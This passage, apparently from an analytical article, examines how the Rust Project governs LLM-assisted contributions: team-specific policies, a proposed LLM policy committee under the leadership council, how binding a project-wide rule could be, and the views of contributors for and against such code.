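Nelson still wants a common rule because it would do the most good where no rule exists, such as in chats, forums, public communications and repositories without an explicit policy. Nelson also hopes the August policy won't be the last from a Rust team, so Nelson evidently doesn't see a common rule and team rules as alternatives.

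In a small project without a rule, it may be enough for maintainers to ask an author about a suspicious PR. This works less well for a contributor who wants to know beforehand what is allowed, or for a reviewer of a later sync who wasn't part of the conversation. The most promising arrangement is probably a default rule that applies until a team writes its own. It would fill the gaps in Cargo, compiler-builtins and hashbrown without requiring Miri's maintainers to give up anything. The default could require disclosure without settling whether LLM-written code is welcome, although traviscross's objection shows that even this would be contested.

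### The LLM policy team

In the summer Scherer proposed a different way out of the deadlock, agreeing on who decides before agreeing on a rule. The council would delegate the power to write and edit the project's LLM policy to a committee of four or five people. According to the Rust Project, they would represent the range of views in the project and be able to make progress despite disagreeing. Everyone should feel comfortable approaching at least one of them. A small committee could also keep up with changes in the AI industry more easily than the whole project.

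The idea was still under discussion in mid-July. In August Nelson reported that the council was considering a sub-team for LLM policy, which would mean fewer "nightmare" decisions that need approval from 30 people.

By 28 November the Rust Project's *Leadership council* page listed an "LLM policy team", described as maintainers the council had selected to work on "our LLM policies". This is very likely Scherer's committee in some form. It isn't clear who belongs to it, when the council created it, or whether it can issue binding rules or only draft them. Searches found no rule from the team by early December, so the August policy and the tool teams' own rules presumably still apply.

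A small committee makes decisions faster, but people may still disagree with them. Project members who would have blocked an RFC may accept a rule from five people they trust, or they may feel that the council has bypassed them. Their reaction depends largely on whether the committee really includes both enthusiastic LLM users and people who want LLMs banned.

### Would the tool teams have to follow it?

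The August policy and Clippy's version of it both have a clause that lets a project-wide rule override them. Miri's guide and rust-analyzer's policy have no known clause of this kind, so a project-wide rule would need some other authority to override them.

That authority could only come from the leadership council, which has one representative from each top-level team. The Rust Project's *Leadership Council* allows the council to coordinate project-wide changes to teams and processes, and to create teams for work that has no clear owner. A project-wide LLM policy fits both descriptions fairly well. But the council must respect the areas it has delegated to teams, and should "almost never" decide against a team's wishes. How a team reviews contributions to its own repository looks like one of those areas.

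The council also decides by consent. With the seven representatives listed in November, a decision needs at least five to agree, ten days for feedback, and no outstanding objection from any of the seven. Each tool team is represented through the top-level team above it, so it could try to stop a rule in the council if its representative took up the objection. This protection is weaker if the council has already handed the decision to the LLM policy team, since a new rule might then not need a council vote.

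Suppose the LLM policy team makes disclosure compulsory everywhere, but rust-analyzer's maintainers want to keep politely requesting it instead. If the council has given the policy team power over all repositories, the new rule would formally override theirs. The maintainers could appeal to the council, which would be expected to look for a solution they can accept. In the meantime they would still be merging PRs, and the council has no administrator access to the project's systems, so it couldn't block them itself. Moderators could act against an author who lied about using an LLM, but probably not against a reviewer who never asked.

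Miri raises the opposite problem, because its rule is stricter than most. A project-wide minimum wouldn't conflict with its mentor requirement, but a project-wide *right* to submit disclosed LLM-written code would, because Miri's maintainers would have to consider patches they now turn away unread. The council's duty to respect teams matters more here, since such a right would commit volunteers to extra work. For these reasons, the LLM policy team is more likely to set a minimum than a uniform rule, if it issues binding rules at all.

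### Contributors on both sides

The long-time contributor in the *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* thread wanted LLM-assisted work judged on its merits and saw a "presumption of inferiority" in the August policy. In their experience, the tools improve the quality of their work, but the policy had led others to treat their contribution as slop.

The move to the mentoring channel may have meant less than it seemed, because the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing code with LLMs* sends people there regardless of experience. Still, it is an odd place to send someone who joined the community before Rust 1.0.

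The contributor is right that the policy sets a higher standard for LLM-created code. Nelson says so, and explains that a polished PR used to be evidence of effort and understanding but no longer is. This is a good reason to be careful with strangers, but a weaker one for being careful with someone whose earlier PRs show understanding. The policy's exception for members of the rust-lang organisation doesn't help experienced contributors outside it.

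The person who wrote the main reply in the thread was sympathetic but didn't concede the point. They said that people who want nothing to do with LLMs had also had a bad year and weren't celebrating the policy, and that the contributor had managed without LLMs before.

Under rust-analyzer's rule, this contributor could open an LLM-assisted PR without asking anyone first, and RFC 3950 would have allowed the same across the project. The revised RFC 3959 would not allow it. But several people, some with small past contributions and others with none, commented on clarfonthey's RFC that they would contribute, or return to contributing, only if Rust adopted something that strict. The project would probably lose some contributors under any single rule, and separate rules at least let people choose a repository they are comfortable with. Separate rules don't help those who object to LLM-written code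 anywhere in Rust, since the code from all these repositories ends up in the same releases.

Nobody knows how large either group is. The planned survey of maintainers and recent contributors is meant to collect more than a yes or no "to the entire concept of LLMs". Neither its questions nor any results turned up in searches. The survey could show whether a minimum rule has wide support among the people who would have to apply it. But it would miss people who have already stayed away because of Rust's position on LLMs, unless the organisers also find a way to ask those who haven't contributed recently.
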